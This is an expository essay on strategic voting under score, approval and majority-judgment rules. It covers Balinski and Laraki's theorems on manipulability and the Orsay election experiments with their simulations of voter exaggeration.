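In a committee, the pivot probabilities may not be fixed, and the effect of a gap between scores may not be proportional to its size. Smith gives an example, restated here with scores from 0 to 10. A voter values A at 10, B at 5 and C at 0, and knows that the others' totals are either A 10, B 11, C 10 or A 0, B 11, C 12. The ballot A 10, B 0, C 0 elects A in the first case and C in the second. The ballot A 10, B 10, C 0 elects B in both. The ballot A 10, B 5, C 0 elects A in the first case and B in the second.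 If the two cases are equally likely, the ballot with the middle score gives the voter an average value of 7.5, and each of the other two gives 5.

Here the best ballot matches the voter's utilities only by coincidence. In another of Smith's examples, one other ballot is known and a second is random, and the voter values A at 1, B at 0.832 and C at 0. Of the scores for B tried in 25 million simulated elections, 0.58 gave the voter the highest average utility, 0.851. The sincere score gave 0.844, and scores of 0 and 1 gave 0.836 and 0.835. Such cases require uncertainty, because a voter who knows all the other ballots can always get the best possible result using only the ends of the scale, by giving the top score to the best candidate who can still win and to anyone better.

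Núñez and Laslier found an equilibrium in which some voters use the middle score. Seven voters score candidates A, B and C with 0, 1 or 2 points. Three voters give 2 points to A only, and one gives 2 points to C only. A fifth gives C 2 points and chooses B's score at random. The last two value B at 6, C at 1 and A at 0, and both give B 2 points and C 1 point. A and C then have six points each, while B has four, five or six.

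If one of the last two voters gave C 0, A would win outright unless B reached six points. If that voter gave C 2, C would certainly win. With ties settled by a fair lottery, each of these ballots yields an expected utility of 1, while the middle score yields 1.11. The middle score does better because it keeps three candidates level, a situation that the model of large elections leaves out. The equilibrium also holds if voters make small random mistakes.

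Such examples limit the claim about exaggeration more than the claim about winners. *Overstating*, a working paper on the same question, reports that voters in small electorates need not overstate their preferences, but adding grades still does not significantly change which candidates can win.

### Where to draw the line

If strategic score voting amounts to approval voting, a strategic voter only has to decide which candidates get the top score. In 1978 the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Peter Fishburn worked out how much of this a voter can decide without knowing how others will vote. A voter who prefers A to B and B to C has eight possible approval ballots. *Approval Voting* shows that approving B alone is never better than approving both A and B, and is sometimes worse. Similar comparisons eliminate every ballot except A alone and A with B. Under plurality voting,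 by contrast, the voter's best choice can be to desert their favourite and vote for B.

From comparisons like these, they concluded that approval voting is the most sincere and the most strategyproof of all single-ballot systems that do not ask voters to rank candidates. The result is strongest when voters divide the candidates into only two classes. Someone who values A and B at 10 and C at 0 should approve A and B whichever ties are likely, because neither vote can hurt that voter. If all voters are like this, nobody has a strategic choice to make, and approval voting elects a candidate whom no other would beat in a majority vote.

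Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, called this assumption about preferences contrived and empirically unlikely. He argued that once voters distinguish three levels of merit, the choice among several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically". Lehtinen's *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting* makes the two positions easier to reconcile. In its account, Brams and Fishburn's case rests on how rarely a voter gains by approving one candidate but not a better one, while Niemi's point is that voters may need strategy even to choose among ballots that avoid this.

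Niemi is right that the voter who values the candidates at 10, 6 and 0 still has to calculate strategically. Both A alone and A with B are sincere approval ballots, but the voter can choose well between them only by estimating the chances of different ties. Brams and Fishburn's result is still valuable because it shows that such a voter never has to abandon A.

The calculation can be easy, however, requiring only a guess about who will finish first and second, and no arithmetic. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, adds a small chance that officials fail to record any given vote to the model, and shows that as the electorate grows, each other candidate's most likely tie for first place is with the expected winner. All other ties become negligible in comparison. The voter should therefore approve everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the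 expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the runner-up. With values of 10, 6 and 0 for A, B and C, the voter approves both A and B if C is expected to win, or if B is expected to win with C second. Otherwise the voter approves A alone.

When all voters follow this rule and expect no exact ties, the winner's number of approvals equals the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the runner-up. Laslier proves that the winner of such an equilibrium would beat every other candidate in a one-on-one majority vote. Supporters of majority rule will welcome this result, but it removes the main reason for preferring score voting. In the Electowiki example, where 51 voters mildly prefer A and 49 strongly prefer B, strategic voters elect A however long the scale is.

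Weber points out that no rule for a single election between two candidates can prevent exaggeration if everyone votes in their own interest. Voters would reveal how strongly they feel only if they had to give something up to show strong support, for example if they had a limited number of votes to use over several elections.

Laslier's result also has limits. If no candidate would beat every other candidate head-to-head, there is no equilibrium without ties, and any expected winner would lose once voters reacted to the forecast. In a different model, with a random number of voters, approval voting can fail to elect even a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

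With four candidates, the best ballot can also approve one candidate but not another whom the voter prefers. Suppose a voter values A at 10, B at 7, C at 3 and D at 0, and thinks any tie will be either between A and B or between C and D, with equal probability. Then *R* is 1.5 for A and C and −1.5 for B and D, so the voter should approve A and C but not B, whom they prefer to C. Under score voting, the best ballot likewise gives 10 to A and C and 0 to B and D, so here a strategic voter does reverse their preference between B and C.

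This requires the unusual belief that B is in contention only when A is, and C only when D is, which voters might hold if they expect a landslide for one of two parties but don't know which. Weber shows that holes disappear if the relative chances of any two candidates being in contention are the same whichever third candidate they might face. This holds, for instance, if each candidate has a strength *w<sub>i</sub>* and *p<sub>ij</sub>* is proportional to *w<sub>i</sub>w<sub>j</sub>*. Then *R<sub>i</sub>* has the same sign as *u<sub>i</sub>* minus the average utility of all the candidates, weighted by strength, so the voter approves every candidate whose utility is above that average.

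*Utilitarian Approval Voting* (2026) proposes that voters rate the candidates on a scale and that a mechanism, rather than the voter, then chooses the threshold above which a rating counts as approval. Honest voters would not have to work out the threshold themselves. But Gibbard's theorem still applies if the mechanism involves no chance, so some voters could gain by misreporting their ratings to change the approvals.

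### What a shorter scale changes

When scores are summed, then, shortening the scale from 0–10 to 0–1 does not change what strategic voters can achieve in a large election. They can still put the full range of the scale between two candidates by using only its ends, so the shorter scale removes only ballots they had no need to use. Whether real voters calculate this way is an empirical question.

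A shorter scale can leave sincere voters worse off. Weber measures how well a rule serves an electorate by giving 100% to a rule that always elects the candidate with the highest average utility and 0% to a random choice. With three candidates, a large electorate and utilities drawn evenly from a fixed range, approval voting reaches 87.5% if everyone approves the candidates they find better than average, compared with 75% for plurality voting. Score voting would reach 100% by definition if voters wrote their exact utilities on a long scale, so cutting the scale to two steps loses an eighth of the possible benefit when voters are honest.

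When only some voters exaggerate, the effect can go either way. In the first section's example, the forty supporters of B exaggerate and the sixty supporters of A do not. On every scale, the forty give B the top score and the others the bottom score. On the scale from 0 to 10, B leads by 16% of the maximum possible total. On a scale of 0, 1 and 2, the nearest sincere ballot for the sixty is A 2, B 1, C 0, and B wins by 140 to 120, a lead of 10% of the maximum. With only 0 and 1, the sixty must decide whether to approve B, whom they find exactly middling. If they approve only A, A wins by 60 to 40, but if they also approve B, B wins.

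## Majority judgment: named grades and the median, 2007 to 2010

Shortening the scale does little to restrain strategic voters as long as officials still add up the points. In 2007 Balinski and Laraki, two researchers at the École Polytechnique in France, proposed majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade rather than the highest total. Most voting theorists had looked for the best way to combine voters' rankings of the candidates into one. In their 2010 book, *Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki argue that voters should evaluate each candidate instead of comparing them.

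### The ballot and the majority-grade

On a ballot for a French presidential election, Balinski and Laraki asked voters to take everything into account and complete the sentence "I judge, in conscience, that this candidate would be" with one of six grades: Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor or Reject. All but the last are translations of grades that French schoolchildren know. Voters may give several candidates the same grade, and a blank counts as Reject.

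Officials then find each candidate's median grade, called the majority-grade. If five voters grade a candidate Excellent, Very Good, Good, Acceptable and Poor, the majority-grade is Good. Three of the five think the candidate deserves at least Good, and three think at most Good, so a majority would oppose any other grade. Galton had made the same argument about a jury's award.

With an even number of voters there are two middle grades, and the majority-grade is the lower one. Pacuit's university lecture slides, *PHIL 308S* (2012), give an example in which eight judges grade A at 7, 7, 8, 8, 11, 11, 11 and 13, and B at 9 five times and 10 three times. A's middle grades are 8 and 11, so A's majority-grade is 8 and B finishes first with 9. Taking the upper middle grade would put A first. Balinski and Laraki choose the lower one because they want to reward agreement. Whenever all of one candidate's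 grades lie between the other's two middle grades, as B's do here, the lower middle grade favours the candidate on whom the judges agree more closely.

When two candidates have the same majority-grade, officials remove one copy of it from each candidate's list and find the median of what is left. They repeat this until the medians differ. Another of Pacuit's examples takes three steps:

| Step | A's grades | B's grades | Majority-grades |
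|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 9, 9, 11, 11 | 8, 9, 9, 10, 11 | A 9, B 9 |
| 2 | 7, 9, 11, 11 | 8, 9, 10, 11 | A 9, B 9 |
| 3 | 7, 11, 11 | 8, 10, 11 | A 11, B 10 |

A wins. The procedure fails to separate two candidates only if their lists of grades are identical.

The preference for agreement also affects ties. De Swart, in *How to Choose a President, Mayor, Chair*, compares a candidate graded Very Good, Good, Acceptable, Poor and Reject with one graded Very Good, Very Good, Acceptable, Reject and Reject. Both have the majority-grade Acceptable. Removing that grade leaves four on each list, and the lower middle one is Poor for the first candidate and Reject for the second, so the first wins. Using the upper middle grades, Good and Very Good, would have given the opposite result. So in a small group, the winner can depend on a convention that voters who don't share the preference for agreement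 have no particular reason to accept.

A large electorate allows a quicker way to break ties. Laraki (2022), in *Electoral reform*, illustrates it with a poll of 737 people before the French presidential election of 2012, which used seven grades. François Hollande and François Bayrou both had the majority-grade Good. Of the respondents, 45.05% graded Hollande above Good and 43.28% graded him below it. For Bayrou, the shares were 34.06% and 40.71%. The largest of these four groups decides the tie. Here it is the group that graded Hollande above Good, so he finishes ahead. If the largest group had graded one of the candidates below Good, that candidate would have lost.

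### Merit and satisfaction

Balinski and Laraki want grades to report merit because a voter's satisfaction with a result depends on too many other things, including the margin of victory and the alternatives. In the 2002 French presidential run-off, the conservative president Jacques Chirac faced Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far right. Many socialists detested Chirac but were delighted to see him crush Le Pen. The same victory over a socialist would have dismayed them. But they could have judged Chirac an Acceptable or Good president whoever his opponent was.

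If voters grade this way, adding or removing a candidate doesn't change anyone's opinion of the other candidates, or the order of the other candidates in the result. Hillinger made the same reply in defense of score voting, and it applies to any method that asks voters for evaluations, whether officials then take sums or medians.

There is some evidence that people distinguish a candidate's merit from their own wishes. In March 2007 the polling firm BVA asked respondents whether each main candidate would make a good president of France and whether they personally wanted that candidate to win.

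| Candidate | Would be a good president | Wish this candidate to win |
|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 60% | 33% |
| Sarkozy | 59% | 29% |
| Royal | 49% | 36% |

Ségolène Royal comes last of the three on whether she would be a good president and first on whether respondents want her to win. Balinski and Laraki conclude that a ballot must ask plainly for an evaluation. The poll supports their point about wording, but respondents' answers had no consequences. In an election, somebody who thinks Bayrou would be a good president but wants Royal to win has a motive to grade the candidates by that wish instead of by merit.

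The grades must also form a common language, and Balinski and Laraki note that many already exist. Professional diving judges know what an 8.5 is, even when they disagree about whether a dive deserves it. People learn these meanings through use, which is harder for voters who go to the polls only every few years, so Balinski and Laraki borrowed the grades of French schools. A longer list of grades lets voters express more, but a shorter one is easier for them to understand in the same way. In 2007, Balinski and Laraki called how to define a common language in general an open question.

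Balinski and Laraki also prefer words to numbers because a voter who sees numbers will almost surely assume they will be added, and may exaggerate accordingly. Numbers can conceal the judgment they are supposed to produce, too. Wine juries often score each wine on 14 attributes and award medals by the total, but Balinski and Laraki report strong evidence that the judges decide on a medal first and then choose points that add up to it.

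### Why the grades should not be added

Officials could still turn Excellent into 5, Very Good into 4 and so on down to 0 for Reject, and add up the numbers. Balinski and Laraki ask why the numbers should not be 10, 7, 6, 3, 1 and −2 instead. The choice of numbers can decide an election, as the earlier example of grades numbered 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 5 showed.

Adding grades makes sense only on what Stevens called an interval scale, where equal differences stand for equal amounts. Balinski and Laraki use Danish school grades to explain what building such a scale would take. The passing grades are 12, 10, 7, 4 and 2, and the system's designers intended them for 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10% of passing students, respectively. The gaps between the grades match these shares. For example, marks from 5.5 to 8.5 are closest to 7, and they cover 30% of the range from 2 to 12.

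Education officials can set such numbers because they have seen the results of many examinations. Election officials would have to announce theirs before seeing how voters use the grades. If a candidate then withdrew, the distribution of grades would change and the numbers would no longer fit. Correcting them could reverse the order of the remaining candidates.

This argument assumes that the right spacing between grades depends on how often people use each one. Someone who believes that Very Good is a fixed distance above Good, however many candidates earn it, will reject that assumption. They still have to say what the distance is, because the word "Very" does not specify it.

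Medians avoid the problem because they use only the order of the grades. Every other order function, a rule that returns the *k*-th highest grade for some fixed *k*, avoids it for the same reason. Balinski and Laraki prove that order functions are the only rules that return the same grade however the grades are renumbered, provided that the renumbering keeps the grades in order and is the same for all voters.

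That proviso is where the common language comes in. Consider three voters who grade two candidates:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Excellent | Good | Poor | Good |
| B | Reject | Very Good | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A wins. But suppose voter 3 is a harsh grader, who says Poor where the others would say Good, and Acceptable where they would say Very Good. If we translate voter 3's grades into the others' language, A's grades are Excellent, Good and Good, and B's are Reject, Very Good and Very Good. The medians are now Good for A and Very Good for B, so B wins, even though no voter's opinion of either candidate has changed.

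If every voter may have a private scale, only each voter's ranking of the candidates has a common meaning. Balinski and Laraki prove that no grading rule gives consistent comparisons in that case, and they present this as a form of the impossibility theorem that Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow showed that, with three or more candidates, no rule for combining rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Balinski and Laraki take his theorem to mean that voters without a common language cannot reach a meaningful collective decision.

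Voters are unlikely to agree perfectly on what the grades mean. Laraki answers sceptics that two voters who both grade a candidate Excellent have much more in common than two who both rank a candidate first. This is a good reason to prefer grades to rankings, but not to prefer medians to sums, since sums of scores also need a common language.

### When voters want the right grade

The results about exaggeration depend on what voters are trying to achieve. Economists call voters' preferences single-peaked if each voter has in mind the grade a candidate deserves and is less happy the further the final grade falls from it on either side. Pacuit's example is a panel of examiners who grade a student's paper by the median. Like Galton's jurors, they have no reason to misreport, because if an examiner moves the median by misreporting, it can only move further from the grade they think is right.

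Balinski and Laraki call a rule with this property strategy-proof in grading. All order functions have it, and Balinski and Laraki prove that no other rule can have it and also meet a few conditions. The rule must treat voters alike and return any grade on which they all agree. The final grade must not fall when a voter raises a grade, and it must rise when all voters raise theirs. The main version of the theorem also requires that small changes in the voters' grades cause only small changes in the final grade.

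If a strategy-proof rule returned a final grade that no voter had given, voters above that grade could not raise it by going higher. Voters below it could not raise it by moving slightly closer either, because a voter who honestly held the closer grade would then gain by reporting the lower one. All the voters could therefore raise their grades slightly without moving the final grade, which violates the condition that it must rise when they all do. So the final grade always matches some voter's grade. It must also stay at the same rank in the list of grades, because switching ranks would make it jump.

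The economist Hervé Moulin had proved a closely related theorem a generation earlier, in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Gibbard's result allows voters to have any preferences. To get around it, Moulin assumed that the options lie on a line, that voters have single-peaked preferences and that they report only their favourite point. Weymark (2011) explains in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* that, under these assumptions, every strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike takes the median of the *n* voters' reports and *n* + 1 fixed points chosen in advance. If the rule must also never pick an option when another would suit everyone better, *n* − 1 fixed points are enough.

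These fixed points act like extra ballots. If three voters report 2, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the fixed points are 0 and 10, the median of all five numbers is 7, the same as the median of the three reports. If both fixed points are 10, the median is 8, the voters' highest report. If both are 0, it is 2, their lowest report. If both are 5, it is 5.

Moulin's theorem allows that last rule, but Balinski and Laraki's conditions exclude it. If all the voters raise their reports, to 4, 8 and 9, the result is still 5. Only fixed points at the ends of the scale avoid this, and they produce the order functions. An economist applying Moulin's theorem to an election might line up the candidates from left to right, which often misrepresents voters' opinions. In majority judgment, Balinski and Laraki instead use the list of grades as the line, and officials apply the median to one candidate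 at a time.

If all the members of a party have honestly graded a candidate above the majority-grade, they cannot raise that grade by exaggerating together. Balinski and Laraki therefore describe order functions as group strategy-proof in grading. But in *Majority judgment and strategy-proofness*, Vannucci (2019) proves that coalitions can manipulate majority judgment even when no individual gains by lying. The proof uses a model where the outcome is the whole list of final grades.

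An exchange of favours shows how this can happen. Suppose three voters think A deserves Excellent, Good and Reject respectively, and think B deserves Good, Excellent and Reject. Both candidates get the majority-grade Good. Voter 1 cares mainly about A's grade and voter 2 mainly about B's. If voter 2 raises A to Excellent and voter 1 does the same for B, both candidates end up with Excellent. Each of the two voters gets the grade they wanted for the candidate they care more about, though neither would have made the change alone.

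### How many voters can move a grade

Some voters may just want the final grade to be as high or as low as possible. For any set of ballots, Balinski and Laraki therefore also count the voters who could raise the final grade by changing their own grade and the voters who could lower it, then add the two counts. They define a rule's manipulability as the largest total that any set of ballots produces.

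With the mean, every voter whose grade lies between the ends of the scale can both raise and lower the final grade, so the total is 2*n*. With the *k*-th highest grade, only voters at or above the final grade can lower it, and only those at or below it can raise it. When all the grades differ, *k* voters can lower it and *n* − *k* + 1 can raise it. The total is *n* + 1 because the voter whose grade is the final grade counts twice. Balinski and Laraki prove that no rule meeting their conditions has a smaller total and that only order functions achieve this minimum.

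So far the median has no advantage over the highest grade or the lowest. It gains one when voters may all want to push in the same direction. Let λ be the probability that a voter wants to raise the grade, and 1 − λ the probability that the voter wants to lower it. The chance that a randomly chosen voter both wants to move the grade in some direction and can do so is then:

[λ × (number who can raise it) + (1 − λ) × (number who can lower it)] ÷ *n*

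Balinski and Laraki compare rules by the largest value this can take over all sets of ballots and all values of λ. The table gives the results for five voters.

| Rule | Can raise | Can lower | Total | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest grade | 5 | 1 | 6 | 100% |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 6 | 60% |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 5 | 6 | 100% |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 10 | 100% |

The median has the smallest worst case because it divides the opportunities evenly. As the number of voters grows, its worst case falls towards 50%, while the mean's stays at 100%. Sports juries move partly in this direction by dropping the highest and lowest marks before averaging the rest. Laraki describes majority judgment as taking this practice as far as it can go.

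These figures measure how many voters can move a grade, but not how far they can move it. Suppose three voters give scores of 2, 3 and 9 out of 10. The median is 3. If the voter who gave 2 gives 10 instead, the median rises six points to 9, while the mean rises by less than three. Fewer voters can move the median, but in a small and divided group, one who can may move it further than the mean.

### When voters want a different winner

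Most voters probably care more about who wins than about whether the final grades are accurate. When they do, no grading rule can make honest grading the best strategy in every case, as Gibbard's theorem would suggest. Balinski and Laraki prove a weaker property, which they call partial strategy-proofness in ranking. A voter who wants to reverse the order of two candidates may be able to lower the leader's final grade or raise the rival's, but never both.

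Suppose A finishes above B, with majority-grades α and β, so α is at least as high as β. A voter disagrees and has given A the grade *a* and B a higher grade *b*.

- To raise B's majority-grade, the voter must have placed B at or below it, so *b* ≤ β.
- To lower A's majority-grade, the voter must have placed A at or above it, so *a* ≥ α.

If the voter could do both, then *a* ≥ α ≥ β ≥ *b*, which contradicts the assumption that the voter graded B higher than A.

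Under score voting, the same voter can usually both raise one candidate's result and lower another's. Balinski and Laraki say that majority judgment "cuts in half the possibility of manipulation", whatever the voter's motives. This is fair as a count of the directions open to a voter, but it doesn't imply that half as many attempts succeed.

A voter who has already graded B above B's majority-grade and A below A's cannot raise B's median or lower A's by changing either grade. The forty voters in the election of a hundred are in this position, so their exaggeration left the medians at 9 for A and 5 for B. The other sixty voters are a majority and all give A a 9, so the forty cannot change A's median whatever grades they give.

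Real majorities are seldom so uniform, and voters closer to the medians have more power. Pacuit gives an example with three judges, three candidates and letter grades from A down to D:

| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | C | C | C |
| Y | D | A | D | D |
| Z | B | D | A | B |

Z wins, but judges 1 and 2 both grade X above Z. Judge 1 cannot raise X's median, because the A they gave X is already above it, but they can lower Z's grade from B to D. Z's median then falls to D and X wins. Judge 2 cannot lower Z's median, because the D they gave Z is already below it, but they can raise X's grade from C to A. X's median then rises to A and X wins. As the theorem requires, neither judge can both raise X's median and lower Z's, but either change is enough to make X win.

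The tie rule creates further openings. In the next example, voter 1 prefers B:

| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Very Good | Good | Acceptable | Good |
| B | Excellent | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

A wins when everyone is honest. Voter 1 has already given B the top grade, but can drop A from Very Good to Reject. A's grades are then Good, Acceptable and Reject, so both candidates have the majority-grade Acceptable. To break the tie, officials remove one Acceptable from each candidate, which leaves A with Good and Reject and B with Excellent and Acceptable. The lower middle grade is then Reject for A and Acceptable for B, so B wins.

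Voter 1 doesn't need to lower A all the way to Reject. If voter 1 lowers A only to Acceptable, the candidates are still tied after two steps, and B wins on the last step because Excellent beats Good. Voter 1 gave B that Excellent, which was already above B's median and could not raise it, but still decided the tie. The theorem limits how a voter can change the majority-grades, but in a small group it does not cover every step of the tie rule. The quicker rule for large electorates avoids this problem because it counts only how many voters gave grades above or below the majority-grade, so raising a grade that is already above it has no effect.

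### What depends on the median, the order and the words

None of these limits on manipulation requires named grades, and most do not require the median either. Any order function is strategy-proof in grading, has the total of *n* + 1 and is partially strategy-proof in ranking. The median also evenly balances those who can raise a grade against those who can lower it, and guarantees that a grade given by a majority becomes the final grade.

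The argument against adding grades is about the scale, and it would hold even if every voter were honest. However, one of Balinski and Laraki's arguments for the median assumes that grades have distances between them as well as an order. If all voters measure these distances in the same way, the median minimises the total distance between the final grade and the grades voters gave. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing the distances.

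Approval voting, which adds up approvals, always ranks candidates as majority judgment would with the grades Approve and Disapprove, because under both methods the candidate with more approvals finishes ahead. The dispute over sums and medians therefore applies only to scales with three or more grades.

An examiner who cares only about the final grade has no reason to misreport under a median, even if everyone on the panel uses the words differently. But without shared meanings, nobody else can tell what counts as misreporting. The harsh grader who gave A Poor and B Acceptable could change those grades to Good and Very Good, and B would win. An official comparing the two ballots would think the voter had exaggerated on B's behalf, but the new grades would also accurately express the voter's opinion as the other two voters use the words.

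## The Orsay experiment and its test of manipulation, 2002 to 2011

The theorems about majority judgment concern what voters could do with their ballots. Balinski and Laraki ran an experiment in Orsay, a suburban town about 22 kilometres from the centre of Paris, to find out what voters actually do. On the day of a presidential election, people who had just voted officially could vote again under a different method at a second polling station nearby. The second vote did not count towards the result.

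### From approvals to grades

The first trial took place on 21 April 2002, with sixteen candidates standing. Balinski, Laraki, Jean-François Laslier and Karine Van der Straeten offered approval voting in five Orsay precincts and in the village of Gy-les-Nonains. Of the 3,346 people who voted officially, 2,597 took part, approving an average of 3.15 candidates each. Jean-Marie Le Pen came third in the official vote in these precincts but eleventh in approvals. In *A live experiment on approval voting*, Laslier and Van der Straeten found that Le Pen and Jacques Chirac converted approvals into official votes at a higher rate than the other candidates.

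Balinski and Laraki began this trial thinking that approval voting was a good idea and ended it with doubts. Only 40.5% of voters approved of the winner, the socialist Lionel Jospin. The ballots also underestimated Chirac's support in the run-off against Le Pen. Estimates from them gave Chirac between 61% and 80%, but two weeks later he won the same precincts by 89.3% to 10.7%. A voter who approved of neither man had no way to show a strong preference for Chirac on the approval ballot.

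On 22 April 2007, Balinski and Laraki tried majority judgment in three Orsay precincts, with twelve candidates and six grades from Excellent to Reject. Of the 2,360 official voters, 1,752 took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Most people needed about a minute. The table shows the official first-round vote in the three precincts alongside the grades.

| Candidate | Official vote | Majority-grade | Graded above it | Graded below it |
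|---|---|---|---|---|
| François Bayrou (centre) | 25.5% | Good | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Ségolène Royal (socialist) | 29.9% | Good | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (conservative) | 29.0% | Good | 38.9% | 46.9% |
| Jean-Marie Le Pen (far right) | 5.9% | Reject | 25.7% | – |

Bayrou, third in the official vote, finished first because more voters graded him above Good than below it, while more graded Royal and Sarkozy below Good than above it. Le Pen finished last of the twelve candidates. The score-voting advocates' page *Balinski & Laraki's Orsay Range Voting experiment* points out that Bayrou also wins if the grades are averaged as points, so his victory did not depend on using the median.

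Voters gave high grades sparingly. Only 52% gave any candidate an Excellent. The highest grade given was Very Good for another 37% of voters and Good for 9%. The average ballot contained 0.69 Excellents and 4.55 Rejects, counting blanks as Rejects. A third of voters gave their highest grade to two or more candidates.

These grades seem to record real preferences. Balinski and Laraki used them to estimate a run-off between Royal and Sarkozy, giving each vote to the candidate with the higher grade and splitting it when the grades were equal. They estimated 52.3% for Royal, who won 51.3% in the three precincts two weeks later.

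Nobody at Orsay could gain anything by exaggerating, as Balinski and Laraki acknowledge, so the experiment does not show how people would grade in a binding election. The same electorate did vote tactically in the official election. By comparing voters' highest grades with the official results, Balinski and Laraki estimate that nearly half of those who favoured a minor candidate of the left or the greens had voted for Royal or Sarkozy.

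Allisson and Brisset (2014), in *Une approche stratégique du vote*, criticised other French trials, of approval and score voting, on similar grounds. They argued that the experimenters treated a vote as a report of the voter's preferences and neglected its role in coordinating with other voters. The experimenters, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2014), replied in *Vote par approbation, vote par note*, disputing how far the information available to voters limits what such trials can show about tactical voting. The criticism has some force at Orsay, because the polls forecast the official vote and anyone who wanted to exaggerate had to guess the front-runners under majority judgment.

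### Ten thousand small elections

Because the trial ballots were probably honest, Balinski and Laraki could use them to simulate exaggeration. They drew 101 ballots at random and found the winner and the runner-up under a given voting method. Then they changed some of the ballots that favoured the runner-up, raising the runner-up as far as possible and lowering the winner as far as possible. If the original winner no longer won, they counted the manipulation as a success. They did this 10,000 times for each method, with two rules for choosing the ballots:

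- **Strong preferences:** everyone who graded the runner-up at least two steps above the winner exaggerates.
- **30% of supporters:** 30% of those who graded the runner-up above the winner exaggerate, however small the difference.

To test other methods, they converted the grades. For summed points, they scored the grades from 5 for Excellent down to 0 for Reject. For approval voting, they tried two thresholds, counting either Good and above or Very Good and above as approval. They also tested Condorcet's method, which elects the candidate who beats every other in separate majority votes. They ran everything twice, first with all 1,733 ballots and then with a subset of 501 whose first choices roughly matched the national vote. The table gives the number of successes in 10,000.

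| Method | All ballots, strong preferences | All ballots, 30% of supporters | National sample, strong preferences | National sample, 30% of supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed points | 9,418 | 8,657 | 9,965 | 9,769 |
| Borda's method | 8,145 | 6,829 | 9,313 | 7,864 |
| Plurality voting | 8,435 | 6,372 | 8,699 | 4,411 |
| Approval from Good | 4,536 | 5,643 | 8,569 | 8,849 |
| Approval from Very Good | 3,559 | 3,966 | 8,407 | 8,557 |
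| Condorcet's method | 5,071 | 1,702 | 7,042 | 4,641 |
| Majority judgment | 3,138 | 3,852 | 6,142 | 5,369 |

Summed points have the worst figure in every column. The comparison with majority judgment is especially useful because both methods count the same six-grade ballots, so the difference comes from counting by order instead of by sum.

In the race between Bayrou and Royal, for example, Balinski and Laraki suppose that in each group of voters who could help Royal, between a quarter and a half change a grade. That is about nine in every hundred voters. Under majority judgment, Bayrou stays ahead, with 42.2% of voters grading him above Good against 42.0% for Royal. Under summed points, Bayrou starts with 304 points per hundred voters and Royal with 277, a lead of 27. If the same nine voters exaggerate as far as they can, most of them shift the margin toward Royal by three or four points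 each. Together they shift it by about 30 points, and Royal wins.

However, Bayrou wins only narrowly under majority judgment. In the scenario, a third of the voters who graded Royal Excellent and Bayrou Very Good lower Bayrou's grade. If half of those voters did so, his share above Good would fall to about 41.2% and Royal would win.

### What lies behind the figures

Balinski and Laraki write that the statistics "clearly show" majority judgment to be more stable against manipulation than the other methods. It is more stable than summed points in all four columns and in four further comparisons that used samples of 201 ballots. The results against the other methods are mixed. When 30% of supporters exaggerate, Condorcet's method does better than majority judgment on both sets of ballots, and plurality voting does better on the national sample. With 201 ballots drawn from the full set, approval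 from Very Good has fewer successful manipulations than majority judgment under both rules, 2,012 against 2,612 and 2,465 against 3,807. Majority judgment has the lowest count in four of the eight comparisons.

Balinski and Laraki's way of counting successes also puts Condorcet's method at a disadvantage. The voters who exaggerate already prefer the runner-up to the winner, so exaggerating cannot change the majority vote between those two. It can only help a third candidate beat the winner. As Balinski and Laraki note, the majority votes then form a cycle, and no candidate beats all the others. They count this as successful manipulation, although no one has been elected yet and what the runner-up's supporters gain depends on how officials break the deadlock.

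The rule about strong preferences happens to favor majority judgment. In the race between Bayrou and Royal, more than half of the voters it selects had graded Royal above Good and Bayrou below Good, so they cannot help Royal by changing their grades. The other rule selects fewer voters in this race, but more of them see only a small difference between the candidates and gave grades close to the median. This probably explains why, on the full set of ballots, switching from the first rule to the other raises majority judgment's count from 3,138 to 3,852 but lowers that of summed points from 9,418 to 8,657.

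It is reasonable to assume that 30% of voters exaggerate, since 31% of Royal's voters said in an election-day poll that a tactical choice most determined their vote. But the test applies the same share to every method. Voters might exaggerate less under a method that seldom rewards it, and the test would then understate the advantage of majority judgment.

The test is also biased in the other direction because the winner's supporters never respond in it. If they exaggerated too, they could restore the original result, as the sixty did in the first section's example. The test may therefore overstate how often exaggeration would change the winner in the end under summed points.

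The 10,000 samples also vary much less than 10,000 elections would, because they all come from one town's opinions of the same twelve candidates. The national sample matches the country's first choices, but its grades still come from people in Orsay. Larger samples resemble the full set more closely, so the success rate should move towards 0 or 100% as the samples grow, depending on whether the exaggerators can overcome the winner's margin in that set. On the national sample, when everyone with a strong preference exaggerates, the number of samples in which they succeed under majority judgment rises from 6,142 with 101 ballots to 7,548 with 201. In an electorate of millions with these opinions, such exaggeration would probably have succeeded under majority judgment too.

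That race was close even when ballots were honest. In honest samples of 201 ballots from the national set, majority judgment elected Sarkozy 5,065 times and Bayrou 4,326 times, so a small change in the ballots could reverse the result. Summed points elected Bayrou 9,463 times, which suggests a fairly secure lead, yet when everyone with a strong preference exaggerated, the honest winner lost in 9,998 of 10,000 samples. This is the most damaging result for summed points, because the closeness of the race cannot explain it.

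A shorter scale can also help when some voters exaggerate and others do not, though how much depends on the election. With all ballots and strong preferences, replacing six steps with two cuts the successes under summing from 9,418 to 4,536 or 3,559, most of the way to majority judgment's 3,138. On the national sample, the same change cuts them only from 9,965 to 8,569 or 8,407. With two steps, the result also depends heavily on what voters take approval to mean. In samples of 201 honest ballots from the national set, Bayrou won 9,465 times when approval started at Good, and Sarkozy won 7,947 times when it started at Very Good.

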